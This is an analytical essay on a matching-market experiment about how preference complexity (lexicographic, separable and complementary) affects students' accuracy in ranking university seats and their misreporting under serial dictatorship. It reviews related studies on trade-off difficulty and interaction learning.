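A person with lexicographic preferences doesn't have to weigh attributes against each other, provided she knows which ones matter most to her. If university comes first, it settles the 3 × 9 × 9 = 243 pairs in which the universities differ, so she needs to look at only one attribute in more than two thirds of all comparisons. Field settles another 81 pairs, and tuition the last 27.

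With separable preferences, the level rankings leave 162 pairs open, but many of these repeat the same trade-off. If Bea prefers C with half tuition to A with no tuition when the field is law, she also prefers it when the field is economics or finance, because the field's score cancels out. The 81 open pairs that differ in two attributes contain only 27 different trade-offs, each appearing three times. Together with the 81 open pairs that differ in all three attributes, that makes 108 trade-offs for her to think about, though her answers to some will follow from her answers to others.

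Now suppose prestige and tuition interact so strongly that her ranking of the universities depends on the tuition, and her ranking of the tuition levels depends on the university. Her ranking of the fields is then the only one that doesn't depend on the other attributes, and it settles just the 3 × 9 = 27 pairs that differ only in field.

She can avoid weighing each of the other 324 pairs separately by first ranking the nine combinations of university and tuition, then treating the result as a single attribute with nine levels. This takes more judgment than before because the level rankings no longer settle any of the 36 pairs of combinations. Under separable preferences, they would have settled 27 and left nine to weigh.

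Milder interactions add less difficulty. Bea's product term is small enough that she always prefers more prestige and less tuition, so the level rankings still settle 189 pairs. But fewer trade-offs repeat, because how she trades field against tuition now depends on the university, and how she trades university against field depends on the tuition. The 162 open pairs therefore contain 144 different trade-offs instead of 108.

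Preferences that take more information to describe don't always make comparisons harder, as conditionally lexicographic preferences show. With three attributes of three levels each, any of the three attributes can come first, and its levels can be ranked in six ways. For each level of the first attribute, there are two choices for the next attribute, six rankings of its levels, and 6 × 6 × 6 ways to rank the levels of the last attribute, because that ranking can depend on the level of the second. That makes 2,592 possibilities for each level of the first attribute, and 3 × 6 × 2,592³, or about 3.1 × 10^11, orders in total.

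There are far fewer separable orders than conditionally lexicographic ones. When two seats share a level of an attribute, that level cancels, so the 351 pairs involve only 171 different comparisons. The answers depend on six numbers, the two gaps between the scores of adjacent levels for each attribute. A standard bound from geometry shows that there are at most about 2.3 × 10^9 separable orders. The person with conditionally lexicographic preferences has more than a hundred times as many possible orders, but she can still compare any two seats one attribute at a time.

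Trade-offs and interactions matter most to someone who ranks seats by comparing their attributes. In the experiment by Hakimov and Khanna, participants have a formula and a calculator, so a methodical participant can calculate each seat's total instead. With Bea's separable formula, the participant would work out nine contributions, three per attribute, and add up the relevant ones for each seat. With the product term, there would be 12 contributions, one for each combination of university and tuition and one for each field. Because this adds little arithmetic, a large difference in accuracy between the two domains would suggest that participants are using shortcuts or find the longer formula confusing.

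### How hard is a single trade-off?

Not every trade-off is difficult. Few people would hesitate to pay one extra dollar a year for a much better phone plan. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure that separates such cases from hard ones. For options x and y with n attributes and weights β₁, …, βₙ, it is

|U(x) − U(y)| / (|β₁(x₁ − y₁)| + … + |βₙ(xₙ − yₙ)|),

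where U is the weighted sum of the attributes. The top is the difference in total value. The bottom adds up the differences on the separate attributes, ignoring which option each one favours. If one option dominates, all the differences point the same way and the ratio is 1, its highest value. If the advantages on each side nearly cancel, it is close to 0. Shubatt and Yang assume that the chance of picking the better option rises with the ratio.

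Suppose universities B and C charge the same tuition, but B has the best field and C the worst. C has 400 more prestige points and B has 400 more field points. If prestige has a weight of 100 and field a weight of 10, C gains 40,000 from prestige and loses 4,000 from field, so the ratio of its net gain to the sum of the gain and loss is 36,000 / 44,000 = 0.82. With weights of 38 and 31, C gains 15,200 and loses 12,400, so the ratio is only 2,800 / 27,600 = 0.10. The person prefers C in both cases, but in the second she has to weigh two advantages of similar size.

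This explains more precisely why lexicographic preferences are easier to rank. With the formula 100U + 10F − T, the ratio never falls below 0.38, even when C has the worst field and full tuition while A has the best field and no tuition. Bea's separable formula can produce much lower ratios. If she compares A at half tuition with B at no tuition, in the same field, A scores 9,000 more than B on prestige but 8,750 less on tuition, so the ratio is 250 / 17,750, or 0.014.

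On this measure, a comparison also becomes easier when the same difference in value comes from fewer attributes. In an example from Shubatt and Yang, three attributes have equal weight and the options are (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5). The first is better by 3 in total, but the separate differences are 7, 8 and 4, so the ratio is 3 / 19 = 0.16. Replacing the first option with (3, 14, 9) keeps its total advantage at 3 but offsets its lead of 7 on the first attribute against its deficit of 8 on the second. The differences are now 0, 1 and 4, so the ratio rises to 3 / 5 = 0.60.

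Shubatt and Yang tested the measure with phone plans that had two, three or four attributes, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte. Participants chose between two plans for a customer whose data usage they knew, and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. As in Hakimov and Khanna's experiment, each question had a right answer. For a customer who uses 10 gigabytes a month, it is easy to see that a plan at $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte is better than one at $10.95 plus $4.45 per gigabyte, and the ratio is 0.99. A plan at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte is also better than the $10.95 plan, but the ratio is only 0.15, because its monthly fee is $21.05 higher and the data costs $28.50 less.

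The experiment covered 662 problems, with an average of 37 choices for each. Every participant made 50 choices, and 10 of the problems came up twice. People contradicted their earlier choice about 5% of the time near dominance, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. They also made more errors, took longer and felt less sure of their choices when the ratio was low.

The results hold when Shubatt and Yang control for the difference in value. This control matters because the ratio is low whenever two options are almost equally good, and people may be careless when little is at stake. Two options can differ a lot in value and still be hard to compare if each has large advantages over the other. About 82.5% of participants reported that they hadn't used a calculator, and the results for them were almost the same as for the whole sample.

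This is good evidence that ranking is harder with separable preferences than with lexicographic ones. It is less informative about interactions, because the measure starts from a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. When attributes interact, each one's contribution depends on the other attributes.

Under Bea's formula with the small product term, C at full tuition is better than B at no tuition in the same field by 9,500. If we start from B and change the university first, prestige adds 12,000 and tuition then subtracts 2,500, for a ratio of 0.66. If we change the tuition first, it subtracts 12,500 and prestige then adds 22,000, for a ratio of 0.28. So Bea can't judge how much tuition matters to her without considering which university she would attend.

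### Can people handle interactions?

Psychologists have studied this problem with tasks whose rules the experimenter sets. In *How many variables can humans process?*, a 2005 study by Graeme Halford and colleagues, participants completed partial descriptions of bar graphs that showed interactions between variables in everyday situations. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable, such as whether the cake has icing, could then change how much the type of cake matters.

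To understand an interaction like this, a person has to consider all its variables together, because she can't break it into parts. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The 30 participants were academics, and their confidence fell too, according to Halford's university (University of Queensland, 2005). Some said that on the four-way problems everything "fell apart" and they had to go back.

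This suggests that four interacting attributes are about the most a student can consider together. But Hakimov and Khanna's product term connects only two, prestige and tuition. That is well within the limit, so the graph results don't imply that their participants will fail. Ranking seats also differs from reading a graph, since a student can write down partial results and come back to them.

A second line of research suggests that people have trouble with much simpler interactions because they tend to add things up. In *The Additive Judge*, Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003) asked 80 students to judge how poisonous various imaginary bugs were. The bugs differed in four features, such as long or short legs, and each feature was either present (1) or absent (0). For half the experiment's conditions, toxicity followed an additive rule,

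50 + 4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄,

and for the other it followed a multiplicative rule, in which each feature multiplied part of the toxicity by a fixed factor. Students learned from 220 judgments on 11 of the 16 possible bugs, with the right answer shown after each. They then judged all 16 without feedback.

The typical error (root mean squared error) was 2.64 with the additive rule and 5.50 with the multiplicative rule. Two details of the design weaken this difference as evidence that interactions make ranking harder.

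Much of the gap comes from one bug. Under the multiplicative rule, the bug with all four features had a toxicity of 72.75, but students saw it only in the test, and no bug in training had a toxicity above 59. A student who rated it 59 and judged the other 15 bugs perfectly would still have an error of 3.4.

The other problem, which matters more for rankings, is that both rules rank the bugs in the same order. The multiplicative rule applies an exponential function to the same weighted sum, 4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄, which changes the bugs' scores but not their order. Because that ranking is separable, the experiment shows that people find it hard to learn and extend a multiplicative scale, but not that they find non-separable rankings harder.

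*Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2008) reviews two further experiments with the same bugs, published the same year, that give some evidence of how people arrive at their answers. Students judged bugs they had seen in training about equally well under both rules, but they judged new bugs much less accurately under the multiplicative rule. A model that adds up the features explained 95% of the variation in judgments under the additive rule but only 46% under the multiplicative rule, where a model in which people recall similar bugs explained 92%.

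When training was ordered so that successive bugs differed in only one feature, students learned the additive rule faster but the multiplicative rule more slowly. This fits the idea that they were trying to work out what each feature contributes, which helps only if its contribution is constant. An applicant who has already judged many similar places can rely on memory instead, but a school leaver who has never attended any university has little to recall.

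The same review covers an experiment that comes closer to non-separable preferences. In that experiment, toxicity first rose and then fell as the weighted sum of the features increased. Adding the most important feature raised toxicity from 50 to 59.6 for a bug with no other features but lowered it from 59.6 to 50 for a bug with all the others, so no sum of feature scores can reproduce the ranking.

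Students did extremely badly, even when the researchers helped some of them by removing random variation and showing the most revealing bugs more often. Only 60% of the students given this help made judgments that correlated significantly with the true toxicity of bugs they had seen repeatedly in training. They could have memorised the 11 bugs but mostly didn't. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that people switch to memory deliberately when they notice that adding isn't working, and that some never switch.

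Participants in these studies had to discover the rule, whereas Hakimov and Khanna tell theirs the formula. The bug studies may therefore be a better guide to what happens outside the laboratory, where people have no formula and must discover their own preferences by thinking about examples. But people may still add even when they know what to calculate. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) found that people used various additive shortcuts to approximate multiplicative problems. The shortcuts were surprisingly accurate, but people got the right answer consistently only when the researchers framed the problem additively.

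The format of the information may also matter. In *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks*, Collsiöö, Juslin and colleagues compared features described in numbers with features described in words. In non-additive tasks, people again shifted away from adding when the features were in numbers, but not when they were in words. Hakimov and Khanna attach points to every level, while real applicants mostly read names and descriptions, so results from one setting may not fully apply to the other.

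If an interaction never changes which of two options is better, as with the multiplicative bugs, a person who ignores it and adds up the attributes' values still ranks the options correctly. But if Bea leaves out her product term and adds up the rest, Law at C drops from first to last among her three seats, which puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order.

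## Does accuracy fall as preferences become more complex?

Hakimov and Khanna expected accuracy to drop twice, once from lexicographic to separable preferences and again from separable to complementary ones. The first drop is large and appears in every version of their experiment. The second is much less clear, possibly because of the formula they used for complementary preferences.

### The experiment

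Hakimov and Khanna ran 30 sessions at Wuhan University in 2024 and 2025, with 27 students in each. They assigned the 810 students at random to five treatments of 162:

- **Accuracy-only.** Students rank all 27 seats and earn more the closer the list is to their true ranking. Nobody receives a seat.
- **Full-list.** Students rank all 27 seats, and serial dictatorship assigns them.
- **Nested-form.** Students fill in the nine-entry form, ranking the universities, fields and tuition levels separately.
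- **Weights-form.** Students also rank the three attributes' levels separately, but give each attribute a weight.
- **Sequential-choice.** Students pick from the remaining seats when their turn comes.

Each student stayed in one treatment but faced all three preference domains over 12 rounds, with a new formula each round, so differences in accuracy between domains can't come from differences between students. In every treatment except sequential-choice, the rounds came in four blocks of three, and each block contained every domain once in random order, so students had about equal practice in each domain.

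The scoring formulas use the points for university (U), field (F) and tuition (T). The software drew new weights for each student and round, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Domain | Score | Ranges of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | aU + bF − cT | a from 90 to 110, b from 9 to 11, c from 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Separable | aU + bF − cT | a, b and c from 30 to 40 |
| Complementary | aU + bF − cT + dUT | a, b and c from 30 to 40, d from −5 to 5 |

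The first row always produces a lexicographic ranking because, even with the least favourable weights, one step up in prestige adds 9,000 points, while the largest possible improvements in field and tuition together add only 4,950.

Students had an on-screen calculator and eight minutes to complete each report, or three minutes for each pick in the sequential-choice treatment. Eight minutes for 27 seats is less than 18 seconds per seat, and students writing a full list also had to order the seats in that time.

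The accuracy-only treatment gives the most direct evidence on how hard the ranking itself is. Its students earned 160 yuan × (1 − Kendall distance) for one randomly chosen round, losing about half a yuan for each pair in the wrong order. According to the instructions in Hakimov and Khanna, the students also learned their Kendall distance after every round. They did not take turns choosing seats, so Hakimov and Khanna simulated the turns. For each group, they drew 100 random priority orders, ran serial dictatorship on the submitted lists, and checked how often a student was assigned the best seat still available to her.

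### The drop from lexicographic to separable preferences

These are the results of the accuracy-only treatment:

| | Lexicographic | Separable | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice accuracy | 92.00% | 67.77% | 70.38% |
| Kendall distance | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Wrong pairs out of 351, approximately | 14 | 46 | 60 |

A student's list missed her best available seat about one time in 12 when preferences were lexicographic and almost one time in three when they were separable. Lexicographic preferences gave the highest choice accuracy in all five treatments, and the lowest Kendall distance in the four where students' reports produced a full ranking. The differences from the other two domains are significant at the 1% level.

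The lexicographic and separable domains can be compared directly because their formulas differ only in their weights. Students see the same seats and points, use the same calculator, and fill in a list of the same length. Anyone who calculated all 27 scores correctly would do equally well in both domains. The drop in accuracy shows that many students didn't calculate every score or made mistakes. Hakimov and Khanna note that a student can often complete a lexicographic list with little use of the calculator, while the other two domains require her to calculate and keep track of many scores.

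On the whole, students with separable preferences seem to have weighed the attributes to some extent rather than ranking the seats lexicographically. If the three weights are equal, sorting the seats by university, then field, then tuition puts about 80 of the 351 pairs in the wrong order, a Kendall distance of about 0.23. The students' actual average was 0.13.

The time limit may still have widened the gap. *When time is money* compares decision strategies when delay is costly. In its computer simulations, choosing lexicographically is a very attractive strategy. Its experiments show that people generally adapt to time pressure, though not always well. A student who is short of time loses nothing by looking at university first if her preferences are lexicographic, but she makes mistakes if they are separable.

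The size of the drop is plausible given how people handle simpler comparisons. In Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment, people chose the worse plan about 5% of the time when one plan came close to dominating the other, and about five times as often when the trade-offs were hardest. Hakimov and Khanna's students put 4% of pairs in the wrong order with lexicographic preferences and 13% with separable ones. The tasks aren't identical, because someone writing a list doesn't consider all 351 pairs one by one. But in both experiments, people were told how much each attribute was worth, and they made more mistakes when an option's advantages and disadvantages nearly cancelled out.

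### Is there a second drop?

In the accuracy-only treatment, whether complementary preferences are harder than separable ones depends on the measure. Choice accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher with complementary preferences, but Kendall distance was worse.

Among the other treatments, choice accuracy was also higher with complementary preferences than with separable ones in full-list, but lower in the other three, by as much as ten points in sequential-choice. When Hakimov and Khanna pool all the treatments, choice accuracy is 16.9 points lower with separable preferences than with lexicographic ones, and 17.6 points lower with complementary preferences. Kendall distance, however, increases slightly more with separable preferences (0.206) than with complementary ones (0.194). They find no robust difference between separable and complementary preferences.

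They suggest that separable preferences already require so much calculation that the extra term makes little difference, and that the calculator makes separable and complementary preferences similarly easy to work out. This is reasonable, since a calculator multiplies as easily as it adds. But the complementary formula has an odd feature that could also explain the result.

### What the complementary formula does to the ranking

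The largest value of U × T is 600 × 500 = 300,000. Since d can be anything from −5 to 5, the product term can range from −1.5 million to 1.5 million. The rest of the formula gives at most 52,000 points, for the best field at C without tuition when a and b are both 40. The product term therefore far outweighs the rest unless d is close to zero.

Suppose a = b = c = 35. With d = 1, the best field at C with full tuition scores 21,000 + 24,500 − 17,500 + 300,000 = 328,000. The same place without tuition scores only 45,500. Working out all 27 scores for d = 1 and d = −1 gives these rankings:

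| Seats | U × T | Places in the ranking, d = 1 | Places in the ranking, d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, full tuition, three fields | 300,000 | 1–3 | 25–27 |
| A, full tuition, three fields | 250,000 | 4–6 | 22–24 |
| C, half tuition, three fields | 150,000 | 7–9 | 19–21 |
| A, half tuition, three fields | 125,000 | 10–12 | 14, 16, 18 |
| B, full tuition, three fields | 100,000 | 13–15 | 13, 15, 17 |
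| B, half tuition, three fields | 50,000 | 16–18 | 10–12 |
| All three universities, no tuition | 0 | 19–27 | 1–9 |

With d = 1, the seats fall into blocks ordered entirely by U × T. With d = −1, the order reverses and only two blocks overlap. If the other weights stay at 35, the blocks separate completely when d is above about 0.74 or below −1.33. These values make up 79% of possible draws.

These are strange preferences for a university applicant. Any d above 0.2 turns the tuition penalty into a bonus at all three universities, though Hakimov and Khanna describe a positive d as weakening the penalty at prestigious universities. As a result, nearly half of the draws produce a student who always prefers to pay more. With d = −1, each point of prestige adds 35 to the score of a free seat but subtracts 215 from a seat at half tuition, so the student prefers the most prestigious university among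 free seats and the least prestigious among seats at half tuition.

A student who notices the pattern can easily sort the seats by U × T and then by field, weighing prestige against field only for the nine free seats. This is close to the procedure for lexicographic preferences, with university and tuition merged into a single attribute.

A student who ignores the product term and adds up the rest puts at least 188 of the 351 pairs (54%) in the wrong order when d = 1, which is worse than a random list. When d = −1, she gets about 29% wrong. If every student had done this, the average Kendall distance in the accuracy-only treatment would have been around 0.4. It was 0.17, so most students must have taken the product into account, at least roughly.

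The complementary domain may therefore have been easy for some students and very hard for others. That would explain why, in the accuracy-only treatment, students with complementary preferences more often got their best available seat but also had more pairs in the wrong order on average. A minority with badly wrong lists can raise that average a lot even if most students choose correctly.

This is an inference from the formula as printed, and the published averages can't confirm it. Comparing students' errors at different values of d could test it. If the explanation is right, students who used the product term should have found the ranking hardest when d was close to zero, because the blocks then overlap and the other terms matter.

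It is also somewhat unclear which attributes interact. The formula multiplies prestige by tuition, but the paper's introduction describes an interaction between field of study and tuition. So does the preregistration, AEA RCT Registry's *Communicating multiattribute preferences* (2024), in which the importance of a tuition discount depends on the field. Replacing prestige with field of study in the formula wouldn't remove the problem, since F × T can reach 700 × 500 = 350,000.

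A misprint in the range of d would matter more. If the true range were −0.05 to 0.05, the product term would be at most 15,000 in either direction, about as large as the contributions of the separate attributes. Students would then face the kind of trade-offs the domain seems meant to create. But the version Hakimov and Khanna issued as a Peking University working paper in January 2026 gives the same formula and range.

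### Why does efficiency loss keep rising?

Students' monetary losses are the clearest sign that complementary preferences cause more trouble than separable ones. Hakimov and Khanna define efficiency loss as (M − R) / R, where M is the total payoff a group could have achieved with truthful reports and R is its actual total payoff. They again use simulated assignments for the accuracy-only treatment.

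| Treatment | Lexicographic | Separable | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 1.93% | 6.80% | 8.87% |
| Full-list | 3.98% | 9.32% | 13.07% |
| Weights-form | 4.19% | 8.53% | 13.18% |
| Nested-form | 3.21% | 7.99% | 16.19% |
| Sequential-choice | 0.32% | 1.10% | 4.14% |

In all five treatments, the loss from misreporting is larger with separable preferences than with lexicographic ones, and largest with complementary preferences. In the pooled regression, it is 4.1 percentage points higher with separable preferences and 8.3 points higher with complementary preferences than with lexicographic ones. Hakimov and Khanna conclude that misreporting leads to larger losses when preferences are more complex.

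That is true of the totals, but students didn't necessarily make more or worse mistakes. The totals also depend on how much there was to lose, which differs between the domains because students disagree more in some than in others.

Every student sees the same points for prestige and tuition, and only the field points differ. With lexicographic preferences, everyone therefore agrees that every seat at C is better than every seat at A. Giving a seat at C to one student instead of another doesn't change the group's total payoff unless their favourite fields differ. A random assignment pays 95 yuan per student on average. If equal numbers of students favour each field, the best possible assignment pays 110 yuan, because everyone can have their favourite field. Random lists would therefore cause an efficiency loss of 15 / 95, or about 16%.

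With separable preferences, the field can move a seat much further up or down a student's ranking. If the weights are equal, the best assignment pays about 119 yuan, and random lists would cause a loss of about 25%.

Under the printed formula for complementary preferences, about half of the students want high tuition and the other half want no tuition. An assignment that accounts for this can give most students a seat near the top of their ranking. The best such assignment pays roughly 135 yuan, so random lists would cause a loss of about 42%.

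In the accuracy-only treatment, the efficiency loss is about 12% of the rough limit set by random lists with lexicographic preferences, 27% with separable preferences and 21% with complementary ones. In the full-list treatment, this share also falls, from about 37% with separable preferences to 31% with complementary ones. Greater disagreement between students could therefore account for the whole increase in efficiency loss from separable to complementary preferences in these two treatments.

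It can't account for the increase in the sequential-choice treatment, where the share more than doubled, from about 4% to 10%, and choice accuracy fell by ten points. Perhaps students who only had to pick one seat calculated fewer scores and were less likely to discover that full tuition was good for them. Whatever the reason, the evidence that complementary preferences are harder than separable ones is stronger in this treatment than in the two where students ranked all 27 seats.

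Hakimov and Khanna also report how many students had justified envy, meaning they preferred a seat that went to someone with lower priority. This adds little to the comparison of domains because there are exactly as many seats as students, so if a student misses her best available seat, someone with lower priority normally gets it. In the accuracy-only treatment, the shares with justified envy are 8.00%, 32.23% and 29.62%, which equal 100% minus the choice accuracies.

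### What can induced scores show?

Hakimov and Khanna set the formulas themselves, so they can change the preference domain while keeping the rest of the task the same. They couldn't do this with real applicants, because an applicant with lexicographic preferences may differ from one with separable preferences in many other ways, such as how much she knows about the universities.

The drawback of this design is that the students had to turn a formula into a list, which applicants don't normally do. The economists Eric Budish and Judd Kessler have criticised experiments that give people their preferences in one format and ask for them in another. Hakimov and Khanna accept the general criticism but argue that they need this design to separate the difficulty of the preferences from the difficulty of reporting them.

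The difference between real preferences and preferences given by a formula could matter most for complementarities. Someone who has always wanted to study law at a famous law faculty may easily rank that combination first, even though a formula for her preferences would need an extra term. But real applicants have to work out for themselves whether one attribute overrides the rest, while Hakimov and Khanna's students could see this immediately from weights of around 100, 10 and 1.

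Errors in such experiments also don't necessarily mean that people can't do the task. In *Discrete Choice under Oaths*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) gave students at the University of Aberdeen preferences over tokens that varied in size, colour, shape and cost. Each level had a stated value. Size, for example, was worth £0.50 for a small token, £2.50 for a medium one and £4.00 for a large one.

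Students calculated the profit on a token by adding the values of its size, colour and shape and subtracting its cost. In each of nine rounds, they could buy one of two tokens or neither.

Students made the most profitable choice 56.3% of the time when the choices were hypothetical, 59.9% with real money at stake, and 64.9% with real money and a calculator. Jacquemet and colleagues conclude that neither the money nor the calculator improved choices. But asking students to sign an oath to tell the truth reduced the number of wrong hypothetical choices by nearly half. Oaths to do the task faithfully or to fulfil one's duty didn't have this effect.

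Many of those students could evidently have chosen better. The same may be true in Wuhan, where part of the gap between lexicographic and separable preferences could reflect how much work students were willing to do, so the choice accuracy of 67.77% isn't a limit on what people can achieve with separable preferences. The gap still matters, because real applicants also decide how much effort to put into their lists.

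### How much other evidence is there?

There appears to be no replication of Hakimov and Khanna's experiment yet. In March 2024 they preregistered the comparison of the three domains, planning for 972 participants and six reporting methods. They added the accuracy-only and sequential-choice treatments later. The first drop in accuracy doesn't depend on these additions, because it also appears in the three treatments that the AEA RCT Registry lists as the main ones.

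Other experiments vary how attributes combine but use different tasks. *A Similarity-Based Process for Human Judgment in the Parietal Cortex* used the same kind of task as the poisonous-bug studies, so it too is about learning a rule from feedback rather than applying a known formula.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a second drop. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, model the mental effort needed to make a good decision. In one of their examples, a shopper who likes fish with lemon can't choose the amount of either on its own, because how much she should buy of each depends on how much she buys of the other. In their model, the decision is easiest when the two goods don't interact, and it becomes harder as they become stronger complements or substitutes. They haven't tested this prediction, because their experiment was about spreading consumption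 over time.

Unlike the shopper, a student ranking seats compares fixed combinations and doesn't have to choose two amounts at once. The model also predicts that a decision becomes easier when one component matters far more than the others. In the lexicographic formula with weights of 100, 10 and 1, the university accounts for about 99% of the variation in scores. In the complementary formula with d = 1 and the other weights at 35, the combination of university and tuition accounts for more than 99%. Gabaix and Graeber therefore give one reason to expect the product term to make ranking harder and another to expect it to make ranking easier. An experiment with a much smaller product term would better test whether interactions add to the difficulty, because no single part of the formula would then decide most of the ranking.

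## How much misreporting comes from the mechanism, and does choosing one option at a time reduce it?

In the accuracy-only treatment, students had nothing to gain from ranking tactically. Students in the full-list treatment got the same kinds of formula, the same calculator and the same 27 lines to fill in, but serial dictatorship then allocated seats from their lists. Choice accuracy was 76.72% in the accuracy-only treatment and 55.76% in the full-list treatment.

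| | Lexicographic | Separable | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice accuracy, accuracy-only | 92.00% | 67.77% | 70.38% |
| Choice accuracy, full-list | 63.89% | 49.54% | 53.86% |
| Gap in percentage points | 28.1 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| Kendall distance, accuracy-only | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Kendall distance, full-list | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The gap is significant at the 1% level in each domain. Hakimov and Khanna call it strategic misreporting. They mainly mean misreporting by people who misunderstand the incentives, but the term also covers people who understand the rule and dislike being disappointed.

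### Why is the gap largest where ranking is easiest?

If a student would have made the wrong choice anyway through miscalculation, ranking tactically doesn't add a second error. The mechanism can therefore cause the most additional errors where students would otherwise get most choices right, as they do when preferences are simple. A larger effect in that case doesn't mean that students with simple preferences rank more tactically.

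A rough calculation supports this. Suppose some share of the full-list students submit random lists, which yield the best available seat about 14% of the time, and the rest do as well as the accuracy-only students. With lexicographic preferences, accuracy would fall from 92.00% to 63.89% if that share were 36%. The share needed to explain the drop in accuracy is 34% with separable preferences and 30% with complementary ones. Real students don't randomise like this, but the figures are consistent with a mechanism that confuses about a third of students, whatever their preferences.

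The domains differ much more in the share of errors the mechanism can explain. With lexicographic preferences, full-list students missed their best available seat 36% of the time, compared with 8% for accuracy-only students, so more than three quarters of the errors appeared only when seats were at stake. With separable or complementary preferences, that share is a little over a third, so most of the errors would have happened without any mechanism.

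### Does the gap measure misunderstood incentives?

Hakimov and Khanna argue that the gap can't come from the length of the list, the complexity of the preferences or a wish to please the experimenter, because these are the same in both treatments. The first two are the same, but it is doubtful that the wish to please is, because the accuracy-only instructions tell students to report their preferences "as accurately as possible", while the full-list instructions explain how the computer assigns seats and leave students to work out that an accurate list is best.

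The treatments also differ in feedback. Accuracy-only students learned their Kendall distance after every round, so they could notice that they had misread a formula and do better in the next one. The full-list instructions don't mention any such feedback. Comparing only the first round, before anyone had received feedback, would remove this difference.

The difference in pay between the treatments is a bigger concern. In the accuracy-only treatment, every pair counted toward pay, so a perfect list earned 80 yuan more than a random one on average. In the full-list treatment, only the assigned seat counted. A student with lexicographic preferences and a low mark could expect all the seats at C and A to be gone. Her remaining options would all be at B, in places 19 to 27 of her ranking. The best of these pays only 40 yuan more than the worst, so she had less reason to spend eight minutes on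 her list than she would have had in the accuracy-only treatment.

But weak incentives can't easily explain the whole lexicographic gap. Sorting the seats by university, then field, then tuition takes little calculation, and students with high marks had plenty to gain from it. That gap is the best evidence for Hakimov and Khanna's reading. The gaps in the other two domains are harder to interpret, because making an accurate list there takes effort and the full-list students had less reason to do it.

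### Which students went wrong?

Students in the full-list treatment knew their exam mark, and accuracy varied with it. Hakimov and Khanna report accuracy of about 77% for marks of 91 to 100, between 44% and 50% for marks of 31 to 70, and about 70% for marks of 1 to 10. They suggest that students in the middle were the most tempted to game the rule. A student with a high mark only has to get the first few entries on her list right, and one with a low mark only has to recognise the best of the few seats left.

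But a student who chooses among two or three seats will often be right by luck. The computer drew the marks at random, so we can work out how often a random list would have succeeded in each group.

| Exam mark | Choice accuracy | Accuracy of a random list | Share of the possible improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91–100 | about 77% | 4% | 76% |
| 31–70 | 44–50% | 8% | 39–46% |
| 1–10 | about 70% | 61% | 24% |

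After this correction, the dip in the middle disappears, and performance gets worse as marks fall. Students with the lowest marks did only slightly better than chance.

We would expect this if students with poor prospects ranked tactically, but also if they just took less care. Early stopping may also have contributed, because the full-list instructions let students stop ranking at any point. A student whose listed seats had all gone received no seat and no money, which was most likely to happen to those with low marks. We therefore can't tell from the pattern by mark whether the students misunderstood their incentives or responded to weak ones.

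### How can a nearly random list lead to good choices?

With separable preferences, the average Kendall distance in the full-list treatment was 0.46, close to the 0.50 of a random list. Yet students got their best available seat 49.54% of the time, more than three times as often as they would have with random lists. Many of them must have carefully ranked the parts of the list they expected to matter.

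Under serial dictatorship, a student who is fifth in line always gets one of the first five seats on her list, because at most four can be taken before her turn. The order of the other 22 doesn't affect which one she gets. If each student correctly ordered only the seats that could matter to her and filled in the rest at random, every choice would be accurate, but the average Kendall distance would still be 0.15.

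A student can also be careless about seats that she has no hope of getting. Suppose she feels sure that her nine favourites will be gone, moves them to the bottom and ranks everything else correctly. She has put 9 × 18 = 162 pairs in the wrong order, a distance of 0.46. If she is right about the nine seats, this does not change what she gets.

Incomplete lists make the measure even harder to interpret. A student who correctly ranks only her ten favourite seats leaves the 136 pairs among the other 17 unordered. Her distance would be about 0.19 if the researchers completed her list at random, and 0.39 if they counted every unordered pair as wrong. Hakimov and Khanna don't say how they scored unranked seats, but their regressions include 7,774 of the 7,776 possible reports, so they can have dropped at most two for being incomplete.

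The accuracy-only students had no such reason to neglect parts of the list, because they earned money for every pair. The difference in Kendall distance between the treatments therefore overstates how much the mechanism confused people. The difference in choice accuracy is more informative, because it counts only errors that kept a student from getting her best available seat.

### Do people misreport when ranking is easy?

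Misreporting is also common in experiments that tell participants what each prize is worth. In Li's 2017 experiment, people ranked a few prizes that were worth the same to everyone. When people submitted lists, 64% of games ended in the outcome that truthful play would have produced, compared with 93% when they picked in turn (reported in Zhang 2026, *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*). These are shares of games, and one person's mistake can change the outcome of a whole group's game, so they can't be compared directly with choice accuracy.

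In *Pick-an-object Mechanisms*, Bó and Hakimov (2020) report a Berlin experiment with groups of eight people and eight objects. Each person earned €22 for getting their favourite object and €3 less for each step down their ranking. Under serial dictatorship, 72% of the individual lists submitted were exactly right. The errors in the other 28% can't be due to preferences that were hard to rank, because participants could have copied the order from their instructions.

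This is close to Hakimov and Khanna's lexicographic result, where the mechanism appeared to lower choice accuracy by 28 points. The match is partly a coincidence, because getting a list of eight exactly right is a stricter standard than making one correct choice. But both experiments suggest that serial dictatorship leads a sizeable minority of participants to misreport an order they know or could easily work out.

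Applicants with much more at stake also misreport their preferences. In the Israeli admissions process for graduate study in psychology, applicants could rank the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. The funding was prestigious and came with no obligations, and the organisers repeatedly told applicants to rank truthfully. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5%) ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

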